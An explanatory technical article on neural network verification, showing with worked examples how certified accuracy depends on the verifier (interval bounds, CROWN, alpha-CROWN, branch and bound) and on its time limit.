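# How certified accuracy depends on the verifier used at evaluation

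## What does a certified accuracy score measure?

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a neural network classifies correctly and for which a verifier, a program that looks for proofs, proves that no perturbation up to a given size changes the prediction. It measures how well the network withstands small changes to its input. Image classifiers are open to adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes so slight that a person would hardly notice them, but which the network puts in the wrong class. Researchers look for such pictures with programs called attacks, but an attack that finds none doesn't prove that none exist, because the search may have been too weak. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that several defences that looked successful at publication later fell to new attacks.

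Unlike ordinary test accuracy, certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, so the same network can have very different scores. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, reports a network that scores 0.62% with the verifier that needed the least compute of those tested and 64.41% with the most powerful, using the same weights and test images. Both scores are correct, because an input goes uncertified if either the network is not robust there or the verifier fails to prove that it is.

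### Robustness at a single input

Take a test image $x$ with correct class $y$, and a perturbation radius $\epsilon$. The perturbation set contains every image that differs from $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ in each of its values:

$$\mathcal{C}_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single value, so an attacker may alter every pixel at once, as long as none changes by more than $\epsilon$. Tjeng and colleagues also exclude impossible images, such as those with a pixel darker than black. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so papers write radii as fractions like 2/255. The usual test settings are CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) at 2/255 and 8/255, and Tiny ImageNet (slightly larger photographs in 200 classes) at 1/255. The usual network is CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers. *Rethinking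 Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) calls it the de facto standard.

The classifier $f$ computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. The margin over a rival class $i$ is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival:

$$m_i(x') = f_y(x') - f_i(x')$$

The network is robust at $x$ exactly when every margin stays positive over the whole perturbation set, that is, when

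$$\min_{x' \in \mathcal{C}_\epsilon(x)} \; \min_{i \neq y} \; m_i(x') > 0.$$

An image's perturbation set includes the image itself, so a network cannot be robust at an image it misclassifies. Certified accuracy therefore cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. In practice, the evaluation code checks for misclassification first. The procedure in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, marks every misclassified image as uncertified and runs a verifier only on the others.

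There are too many possible images to check the condition by brute force. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at 2/255 each can take up to five whole-number levels, which makes roughly $10^{2147}$ images, before counting the fractional values that the definition also allows. An efficient method that always works is unlikely to exist, because computing the minimum exactly is NP-hard, as Kaulen and colleagues note. With every known exact algorithm, the running time can increase extremely fast as the network grows.

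### Proved, disproved, undecided

Most verifiers compute a lower bound on the smallest margin instead of its exact value. If the bound is positive, so is the true minimum, which proves the network robust over the perturbation set. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example using a toy network with two inputs and two classes. The smallest margin over the perturbation set is 0.3, so the network is robust. Interval bounds, which take the least compute, guarantee only that the margin is at least −0.6, so they fail to certify the network.

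So a verifier has three possible verdicts on an input:

- *Proved*: every image in the perturbation set gets the correct class.
- *Disproved*: the verifier has found a particular image in the set that the network misclassifies.
- *Undecided*: it has neither a proof nor a counterexample, because its bounds were too loose or because time ran out.

The annual competition for these tools uses the same three outcomes. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The rules define a problem instance as a network, a property to check and a timeout. Certified accuracy counts only the proved inputs and treats the other two outcomes as failures. If a verifier proves the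 property for half of a network's test images, the network gets the same score whether the verifier found counterexamples for the other half or timed out or returned "unknown" on them.

How to read the score depends on whether the verifier is sound and whether it is complete. A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for an input where the network is not robust. A sound verifier is also complete if, given unlimited time, it would either prove or disprove robustness for every input. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete because they reason about an outer approximation, a region that contains all the outputs the network can produce on the perturbation set and usually many that it cannot. More running time does not shrink that region. Complete verifiers avoid this limitation by splitting each input's verification problem into smaller ones (branch and bound) or by giving a solver an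 exact encoding of the network. In practice, time is limited, and Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that the user can raise the limit and settle more inputs.

### Why the score is a lower bound

Write $V$ for the verifier and $T$ for the compute budget, which in most papers means a timeout per input. Let $P_{V,T}$ be the set of test inputs that $V$ proves robust within $T$, let $R$ be the set on which the network truly is robust, and let $A$ be the set on which a given attack finds no misclassified image, the unperturbed one included. If $V$ is sound, everything in $P_{V,T}$ is also in $R$. And everything in $R$ is in $A$, since no attack can find a misclassified image where none exists. Dividing the sizes of the three sets by the number of test inputs gives

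$$\text{certified accuracy}_{V,T} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{adversarial accuracy}.$$

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) also states that certification underestimates robustness and attacks overestimate it. People care about the true robustness, which lies between these two estimates and is usually unknown.

The lower and upper bounds on true robust accuracy sometimes coincide. Tjeng and colleagues ran a complete verifier on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. It found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust, so true robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%. (They call this quantity "adversarial accuracy", a phrase that later papers use for the result of an attack.) For a network with the same architecture but different training, the same verifier could not settle every image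 within its limit of 1,200 seconds per image, so true robust accuracy could lie anywhere from 92.79% to 95.79%. For a third network, the range was 69.19% to 85.64%, wide enough that quoting only the lower bound would mislead.

The gap has not gone away with better tools. Ladner and colleagues list two current CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, both trained with MTL-IBP and evaluated with the strong verifier α,β-CROWN, using a cutoff of 1,000 seconds per image. The standard CNN7 has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images timing out. A wider version has 60.28%, with 14.33% timing out. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but some or all of the timed-out images may be robust, so true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wide one. These figures show that the standard network is easier to verify, which is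 a different property from robustness, and they don't establish which network is more robust.

A certified accuracy score always depends on the verifier $V$ and the time limit $T$, but published definitions tend to obscure this. Mao and colleagues call a classifier certifiably robust at an input if it is robust there and some sound verifier certifies it. Taken literally, that makes certified accuracy equal to true robust accuracy for networks like CNN7, because a complete verifier with unlimited time would prove every robust input. But they measured the share of inputs that their chosen verifiers proved robust within 1,000 seconds each. Kaulen and colleagues define the score through complete verification and treat the result of methods that need less compute as an under-approximation of it, but their complete verifier also stops at 1,000 seconds.

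### More effort can only raise the score

For a fixed network, a more precise verifier or a longer timeout can raise the certified accuracy score but cannot lower it. Suppose verifier $V'$ is at least as precise as $V$, meaning that its lower bound on the smallest margin is at least as high on every input. Then $V'$ proves everything that $V$ proves, because its bound is positive wherever the bound from $V$ is positive. Similarly, if a verifier finds a proof after 80 seconds, it also finds it when the limit is 1,000 seconds, as long as nothing else about the run changes. Because the verifiers are sound, the score cannot exceed true robust accuracy.

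The argument holds only if one verifier is at least as precise as the other on every input, and a slower verifier may not be when it has a time limit. On one of their digit networks, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier timed out on 372 images that an older, incomplete verifier had certified, even though theirs certified more images overall. Running several verifiers and counting an input as certified if any of them proves it avoids this problem. If all of them are sound, the combined verifier is sound, and its score is at least as high as that of any member run with the same limits. This is common practice, partly because it saves time. Mao and colleagues start with interval bounds, then use the somewhat tighter CROWN-IBP bounds, and run the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB only on the remaining inputs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses a similar four-stage cascade.

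All this assumes that the verifier is sound, but verifiers are software and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one faulty result for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances. They counted 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for an early prototype called Agate. (These counts include both wrong verdicts and claims of a counterexample that came without one.) *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes test problems that can be proved robust by hand, but on which several verifiers returned "not robust". Such an error can make a network's score too low. A false "proved" is worse, because it breaks the left-hand inequality and gives someone a guarantee that does not hold. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while the network runs in floating-point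 arithmetic. For the leading tools, these errors look far too small to explain a difference of 60 percentage points.

### Training networks for certification

Verifiers usually cannot prove the robustness of ordinary networks, or even of networks trained to resist attacks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.26% accuracy under a strong attack at 2/255, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. Certified training methods aim to produce networks whose robustness verifiers can prove.

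Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss, which is the largest training loss anywhere in the perturbation set. Computing it is as hard as verification, so every method uses an approximation. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst image that an attack finds, which can underestimate the worst-case loss but never overestimate it. Certified training uses bounds, and Mao and colleagues divide its methods into two families.

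The older family trains on a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss. IBP training computes that bound with interval bounds throughout the network, while CROWN-IBP training uses interval bounds for the inner layers and a tighter linear bound for the output. If the usual cross-entropy loss, $\ln\bigl(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i}\bigr)$, is below $\ln 2$, every margin $m_i$ must be positive. So when the margins are sound lower bounds, a training loss below $\ln 2$ on an image certifies that image. These methods lower ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured 67.49% for IBP training, against 91.27% for the same architecture with standard training.

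The newer family deliberately gives up soundness during training to win some of that accuracy back:

- SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box around an image that an attack has found, instead of for the whole perturbation set.
- TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
- STAPS does what TAPS does, but starts from SABR's small box.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval-bound loss.

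With MTL-IBP, ordinary accuracy in the same setting rises to 78.82%, but a loss below $\ln 2$ no longer certifies anything. SABR's loss covers only the small box, not the rest of the perturbation set, and Müller and colleagues say that it is generally not a sound over-approximation.

Training with an unsound loss does not invalidate the certificates a network later receives, because a certificate states only that the finished network $f$, with its weights fixed, assigns class $y$ to every image in $\mathcal{C}_\epsilon(x)$. The verifier takes the weights and the image $x$ as input and checks the entire perturbation set, so its proof does not involve the training loss. A proof from a sound verifier means the same thing whether the weights came from MTL-IBP, came from adversarial training or were chosen at random. Even a sound training loss could not replace this step, since it covers training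 images, whereas certified accuracy is measured on test images that the network has never seen.

Unsound training changes how hard it is to find a proof of robustness. Training with IBP produces weights that keep interval bounds tight, so those bounds are often enough to certify the network. SABR and MTL-IBP do much less to tighten them, and De Palma describes the newer methods as relying on branch and bound after training. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) also found that networks trained with one relaxation could score lower when the verifier used another.

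## How do interval and linear bounds judge the same network?

Interval bounds and CROWN both compute a lower bound on the margin. Interval bounds use a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. CROWN bounds the margin with a linear function of the input, which holds more information but takes longer to compute. A small hand-worked example shows how this difference can change whether an image is certified.

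Take a classifier with two classes, and let an attacker change two input values. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two changes, scaled so that each lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that near a certain image the margin is

$$m(x_1, x_2) = c - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The activation function is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Without a perturbation, both ReLU terms are zero, so $c$ is the margin on the original image.

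If both ReLU inputs are positive, the two terms add up to $2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, its term is at most 2. The exact minimum of the margin is therefore $c - 2$, reached at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, so the network is robust at this image exactly when $c$ is greater than 2.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation starts from the limits on the input and works forward, one layer at a time. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector $b$. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$, and update the two separately:

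$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r.$$

The matrix $|W|$ is $W with its minus signs removed, because the radius has to cover the worst combination of inputs. An input with weight −3 can raise the sum by three times its radius, just as an input with weight 3 can. The new limits are $l = \mu' - r'$ and $u = \mu' + r'$. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the limits after it are $\mathrm{ReLU}(l)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$.

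At the last layer, the bound on the margin between two classes can be tighter if their scores are subtracted before they are bounded. Suppose the correct class scores $2h$ and the rival scores $h$, where $h$ lies between 1 and 2. If the scores are bounded separately, the correct class gets at least 2 and the rival at most 2, so the guaranteed margin is 0. Subtracting the formulas first gives a margin of $h$, which is at least 1. Gowal and colleagues subtract first, by merging the subtraction into the weights of the last layer. They estimate that the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two forward passes, where a forward pass is one ordinary run of the network on one image.

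In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. The weights of the first layer are all 1 or −1, so $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ each have centre 0 and radius 2. After the ReLU step, each neuron lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting both upper limits from $c$ gives

$$m \ge c - 4,$$

which is 2 below the true minimum.

The bounds on each neuron are exact, since each ReLU can reach 2. But the first reaches 2 only at $(1, 1)$ and the second only at $(1, -1)$, so no input brings both to 2. Interval propagation does not track that the two neurons share their inputs, so it allows both to reach 2 together. The pairs of values that the neurons can take fill a triangle, where their sum is at most 2, while the intervals describe a square with sides of length 2, half of which is unreachable. Müller and colleagues point out that this error arises even though the box is the smallest one that contains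 the true region, and that such errors accumulate quickly from layer to layer.

Interval bounds can be loose even for a network with a single input. The function $|x|$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and for $x$ between −1 and 1, interval bounds put it between 0 and 2, although it never exceeds 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) recounts an earlier proof that no ReLU network that computes $|x|$ has exact interval bounds on every input range.

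### CROWN: replacing each ReLU with straight lines

CROWN keeps the dependence on shared inputs by waiting longer to replace formulas with numbers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced it. Baader and colleagues note that DeepPoly, which appears under its own name in many papers, is mathematically identical to CROWN.

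The method needs limits $l$ and $u$ on the input of every ReLU before it can start. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU leaves its input unchanged over the whole perturbation set, and if $u \le 0$, it always outputs zero. Both cases are linear and lose nothing. Only an unstable neuron, with $l < 0 < u$, needs an approximation, and CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

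The upper line is the chord that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at $z = l$ and $z = u$. The lower line passes through the origin with slope $\alpha$, and any slope from 0 to 1 keeps it below the ReLU. The rest is substitution:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output with one of its lines. A lower bound on the margin needs the lower line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the chord where the coefficient is negative.
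3. Replace each $z$ with its formula in terms of the layer before, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the input is left.

The result is a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the perturbation set, $m(x) \ge a^\top x + d$. A linear function takes its minimum over a box at a corner, so the last step has a closed form. If the original image is $x_0$ and the radius is $\epsilon$,

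$$\min_{x} \; (a^\top x + d) \;=\; a^\top x_0 + d - \epsilon\,\|a\|_1,$$

where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

In the example, $l = -2$ and $u = 2$ for both neurons, so the chord is $\tfrac{1}{2}z + 1$. Both ReLUs have a coefficient of −1 in the margin, and both therefore take the chord:

$$m \;\ge\; c - \left(\tfrac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1\right) - \left(\tfrac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1\right) \;=\; c - 2 - x_1 \;\ge\; c - 3.$$

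The $x_2$ terms cancel in the subtraction, but interval propagation cannot use this because it has already replaced the expressions containing $x_2$ with numerical bounds. CROWN removes half of the resulting looseness. The other half remains because CROWN uses chords as upper bounds on the ReLUs, and these lie above the ReLU everywhere except at their ends.

Suppose the margin has this form for four test images, with $c$ equal to 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5. The network classifies all four correctly.

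| Margin on the original image, $c$ | Interval bound, $c-4$ | CROWN bound, $c-3$ | Exact minimum, $c-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| **Share above zero** | **25%** | **50%** | **75%** |

Certified accuracy is 25% with interval bounds and 50% with CROWN, while true robust accuracy is 75%. Neither verifier can distinguish the third image, which is robust, from the fourth, which has a counterexample at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$. Gowal and colleagues also saw in real networks that the verified error rate (100% minus certified accuracy) "varies greatly with the verification method", and they used an exact solver to compare training methods.

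### The slope of the lower line

The slope $\alpha$ is a free choice. The original CROWN paper sets it to 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. That area is $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha l^2$ on the negative side and $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)u^2$ on the positive side, so the total is always smallest at one of the two extremes. An older method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the chord. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN's rule increased the average certified radius by 26% over Fast-Lin, but the time per image rose from about 9 to 17 seconds.

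However, a small area does not guarantee a good bound, and CROWN can be looser than interval bounds even though it is usually tighter. Consider a different margin, $c + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 1)$, with the same limits on $x_1$ and $x_2$. The ReLU's input lies between −1 and 3, so the rule sets the slope to 1. CROWN's lower bound is then $c + x_1 + x_2 + 1$, which has a minimum of $c - 1$. Interval bounds use the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative, and they give $c$, which is exact.

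The choice between interval and linear bounds has a large effect on the certified accuracy of some real networks. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) verified small IBP-trained convolutional networks, each in several ways. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), interval bounds certified 89.32% of the test images and CROWN's linear bounds only 34.74%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 26.66% and 17.32% at 8/255, and a closer 41.25% and 39.17% at 2/255. The interval proofs are as valid as CROWN's, so the low CROWN score does not show that the digit network is fragile. This is one more reason to combine verifiers in a cascade.

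A verifier can also search for better slopes. In the last example, slope 0 turns CROWN's bound of $c - 1$ into the exact $c$. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adjust the slopes of all unstable neurons by gradient steps to raise the lower bound on the output, keeping every slope between 0 and 1. Any slopes in this range give a sound bound, so the search can stop at any point. This method is usually called α-CROWN.

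ReLU outputs are at least 0 and at least $z$, and the chord bounds them from above. These three constraints form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$. Minimising the margin under the triangle constraints for every neuron is a linear program (LP), an optimisation problem that solvers can handle exactly. CROWN uses one lower line per neuron where the LP keeps two. With $l$ and $u$ fixed, CROWN with the best possible slopes gives the same bound as the LP, and no choice of slopes gives a higher one. Xu and colleagues report that the gradient search for these slopes runs one or two orders of magnitude faster than an LP solver, because it runs well on graphics processors (GPUs).

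Yet α-CROWN can produce a tighter bound than that LP. The limits $l$ and $u$ in the deeper layers depend on slopes in earlier layers, so the search can tighten those limits too, which shrinks the triangles. An LP solver has to treat the limits as fixed to keep the problem linear. In one case that Xu and colleagues plot, the LP bound is well above the bound from CROWN with its default slopes, but the gradient search soon passes it. A new LP built on the improved limits then gives a slightly better bound still.

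For the four images, α-CROWN still gives $c - 3$ and certifies the same two. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) state in *Beta-CROWN* that a slope is free only where the weight that follows the neuron is not negative. Both ReLUs in the example are followed by negative weights, so the calculation uses only the chords and $\alpha$ never appears. The limits −2 and 2 are already exact, so they can't be tightened either.

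### Where the inner-layer limits come from

The four-step procedure takes $l$ and $u$ for every inner neuron as given, and a verifier can get them in several ways. The original CROWN treats each inner neuron as an output and runs the whole backward substitution for it, layer by layer from the first. These substitutions account for most of the computation. For a network with $L$ layers of $n$ neurons, a forward pass takes on the order of $Ln^2$ operations and the original CROWN takes on the order of $L^2n^3$, which is $Ln$ times as many.

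CROWN-IBP avoids most of this work. It computes the bounds for all inner layers in one sweep of interval propagation, then runs a single backward substitution from the output. Zhang and colleagues designed it for training, which requires new bounds for every image at every step. The backward substitution takes about as much computation as one forward pass per class. Ignoring constant factors, a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons and ten classes requires about 10 forward passes with CROWN-IBP and about 7,000 with full CROWN. In 2019 the gap was even wider for convolutional layers, because GPUs had no efficient operation for the matrix products that full CROWN computes between two such layers.

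| Verifier | Limits for inner layers | Bound on the margin | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Intervals | Intervals | 2 forward passes |
| CROWN-IBP | Intervals | Backward substitution | One forward pass per class |
| CROWN | Backward substitution for each neuron | Backward substitution | $Ln$ forward passes |
| α-CROWN | Usually CROWN, often with optimised slopes | Backward substitution with optimised slopes | A new bound computation for every gradient step |

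CROWN-IBP and CROWN agree on the four images, because the example has only one hidden layer and intervals are exact for a single linear layer on a box. They can disagree as soon as there is a second one. Write $s$ for the sum of the two ReLU terms, which truly lies between 0 and 2, and feed it into two new neurons with inputs $v = 3.5 - s$ and $w = s$. Let the margin be

$$m = 3.7 - \mathrm{ReLU}(v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(w).$$

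$v$ and $w$ are never negative, so both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and $s$ cancels. The margin is therefore 0.2 over the whole perturbation set, so the network is robust.

Interval propagation puts $s$ between 0 and 4, and so puts $v$ between −0.5 and 3.5. That makes the neuron look unstable, and CROWN-IBP has to replace its ReLU with the chord $0.875\,(v + 0.5)$. The cancellation is then incomplete:

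$$m \;\ge\; 3.7 - 0.875\,(4 - s) - s \;=\; 0.2 - 0.125\,s.$$

The chords in the first layer allow $s$ to be as large as 3, so the final bound is −0.175 and the image stays undecided. Full CROWN first runs a backward substitution for $v$, which is the earlier calculation with $c = 3.5$ and shows that $v$ is at least 0.5. The neuron is therefore stable and needs no chord, and the bound on the margin is exactly 0.2 when the lower lines in the first layer have slope 0.

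Both cases use the same rules for backward substitution from the output but reach opposite verdicts, so "verified with CROWN" does not identify a verifier. The limits for the hidden layers could come from interval arithmetic, from CROWN or from optimisation, and readers need to know which to reproduce a score or compare it with another. The same ambiguity affects LP verifiers. Xu and colleagues observe that most verifiers of the time built their LPs on limits from CROWN-like methods with default slopes, or from weaker methods such as interval arithmetic, which makes the LP's answer looser than necessary.

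### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Better slopes and inner limits still leave a gap. In the first example the LP also gives $c - 3$, for a reason that applies to every method that approximates each ReLU separately. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, both ReLUs receive the input 1 and output 1, but the chord allows an output of 1.5. The point $(1, 1.5)$ is a weighted average of two points on the ReLU's graph, $(-2, 0)$ with weight 1/4 and $(2, 2)$ with weight 3/4. Any convex region that contains the graph also contains all such averages. So no convex constraint that involves only a neuron's input and output can rule out 1.5, and with both neurons at 1.5 the margin is $c - 3$.

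In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that a large family of verifiers, including CROWN, DeepPoly and several methods based on the dual problem, can do no better than the triangle LP with the tightest inner limits that such LPs can supply. They then measured how much this restricts verification in practice by solving separate LPs for the limits of every inner neuron and then for the output. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time.

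For small digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, their error rates translate into these certified accuracies:

| Training | Radius | Backward linear bounds | Best one-neuron LP | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Most that can be robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.57% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% |
| Certified, with linear bounds | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 85.55% |

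The backward linear bounds in the table come from a close relative of CROWN with fixed slopes. For the adversarially trained network, solving every LP to optimality adds about 10 points of certified accuracy, and the exact solver adds another 27. Better slopes or inner limits within this family could not have recovered those 27 points. For the network trained with linear bounds, the fastest verifier is within 4 points of the exact answer. This limit of linear bounds applies to both networks, but it matters much less for the second, whose weights already suit them.

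Training cannot always eliminate the gap, though. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes $\max(x, y)$ has exact triangle bounds on every input box. For example, when both inputs are between 0 and 1, the triangle LP allows the obvious construction, $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$, to reach 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. But one-neuron linear bounds can be exact for any convex piecewise linear function of a single variable if the network has the right form. They are exact for $|x|$ between −1 and 1, for instance, because the chords that bound the two ReLUs from above add up to the constant 1.

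The one-neuron limit applies only to methods that treat a ReLU as a function of one number, its total input $z$. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) also handle one neuron at a time, but they use separate bounds on the values that make up $z$. In the example, this gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) \le x_2 + 1$, because $x_1$ is at most 1 and $x_2 + 1$ is never negative. Likewise, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$. The two ReLUs therefore sum to at most 2, so the margin is at least $c - 2$, which is the exact minimum and certifies the third image.

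A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many constraints of this kind, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues find the most useful one in time proportional to the number of inputs. On their test networks, a fast backward method that uses these constraints certified more images than the triangle LP. Other verifiers relax several neurons jointly, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even the tightest convex relaxation of each whole layer can miss a network's exact minimum by an arbitrarily large amount.

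## How do complete verifiers settle what the bounds leave open?

Complete verifiers overcome the limits of convex relaxation by dividing the perturbation set into parts and bounding each part separately, usually with branch and bound, an optimisation technique from 1960. A relaxation that is too loose for the whole set is often tight enough for part of it, and if every part has a positive bound, the network is robust over the whole set. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* that many exact methods are forms of branch and bound, including the mixed-integer approach of Tjeng and colleagues.

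### The loop

The verifier works on one margin at a time, so it may have to run the following loop for each rival class:

1. *Bound.* Compute a lower bound on the margin for the current case. If it is positive, the case is settled.
2. *Attack.* Otherwise, run the network on a promising image from the case. If the margin there is negative, the image is a counterexample and the search ends with "disproved".
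3. *Choose.* Pick a neuron that is still unstable.
4. *Split.* Replace the case with two new ones. In one, the neuron's input is at least zero, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged. In the other, the input is at most zero, so the ReLU outputs zero. Neither case needs a chord for this neuron.
5. *Stop or repeat.* If no open cases remain, the margin is positive everywhere. If time or memory runs out first, the verdict is "undecided". Otherwise, go back to step 1 with an open case.

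The attack in step 2 can take very little compute. CROWN's bound is a linear function of the image, so the signs of its coefficients determine which corner of the perturbation set minimizes it. The verifier only needs to run the network once, at that corner.

The third of the four images in the earlier example has $c = 2.5$, so its margin is

$$m = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

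The true minimum is 0.5, but CROWN's bound is −0.5. Branch and bound closes the gap with two splits:

| Case | Linear lower bound on the margin | Its minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set (the root) | $0.5 - x_1$ | −0.5 | Split on $x_1 + x_2$ |
| $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ | $1.5 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)$ | 0.5 | Settled |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ | $1.5 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | −0.5 | Split on $x_1 - x_2$ |
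| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ | $2.5 - x_1 - x_2$ | 0.5 | Settled |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ | $2.5 - 2x_1$ | 0.5 | Settled |

At the root, the linear bound is lowest along the edge $x_1 = 1$. The corner $(1, -1)$ lies on this edge, but its true margin is 0.5, so it is not a counterexample. After the first split, each case has one chord left. The bound rises to 0.5 in the case with $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, but in the other case it is still −0.5, at the corner $(1, 1)$. The second split removes the last chord.

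A verifier that runs out of time after the first split returns "undecided", even though it has already settled half of the set. Its bound for the whole set is the lowest bound among the cases, which is still −0.5. The search can therefore make progress without changing the bound.

The fourth image, with $c = 1.5$, needs no splits because the attack at the root finds a margin of −0.5 at $(1, -1)$, which disproves robustness. CROWN has already proved the first two images robust, so a complete verifier reports the network's true robust accuracy of 75%.

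A verifier could also split the range of an input value. Splitting the example at $x_2 = 0$ and recomputing the limits gives a bound of about −0.17 in each half, which is better than −0.5 but still negative, so it settles neither half. De Palma and colleagues report that input splitting works poorly on large convolutional networks, where a single image has thousands of values. The leading tools for image classifiers therefore split on neurons.

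### Complete in principle, exponential in the worst case

Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is a linear function of the image within each case, and the splits are linear constraints. An LP solver can then find the smallest margin in each case exactly. With $N$ unstable neurons there are at most $2^N$ cases, so the search is finite. Wang and colleagues use this argument to prove that their verifier is complete.

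The proof of completeness requires activation functions made of straight pieces, like the ReLU. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2025) extended branch and bound to general nonlinear functions, but the proof does not apply to smooth ones, because splitting a smooth curve produces shorter curves instead of straight lines.

The number of cases is also why complete verifiers time out. With 50 unstable neurons there can be more than $10^{15}$ final cases, and convolutional networks have thousands of neurons. Branch and bound is practical only because it can settle many cases early. If a case has a positive bound after the verifier splits 10 of the 50 neurons, it can skip up to $2^{40}$ final cases below that one. Wang and colleagues say that most real runs finish or time out long before the verifier has split every unstable neuron.

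Complete verifiers need tight bounds to settle an input early, and for some networks almost all the bounds are loose. Mao and colleagues tested an adversarially trained digit classifier that kept 98.97% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.1, but they certified none of the first 10 test images within 1,000 seconds each.

### How β-CROWN uses the splits

A split makes one ReLU linear and also restricts which images the case covers. Ordinary CROWN can use the linear ReLU but not the restriction, because its last step minimises over the whole perturbation set. This made no difference in the example, because a worst corner for each case lies inside that case, but it often matters in larger networks.

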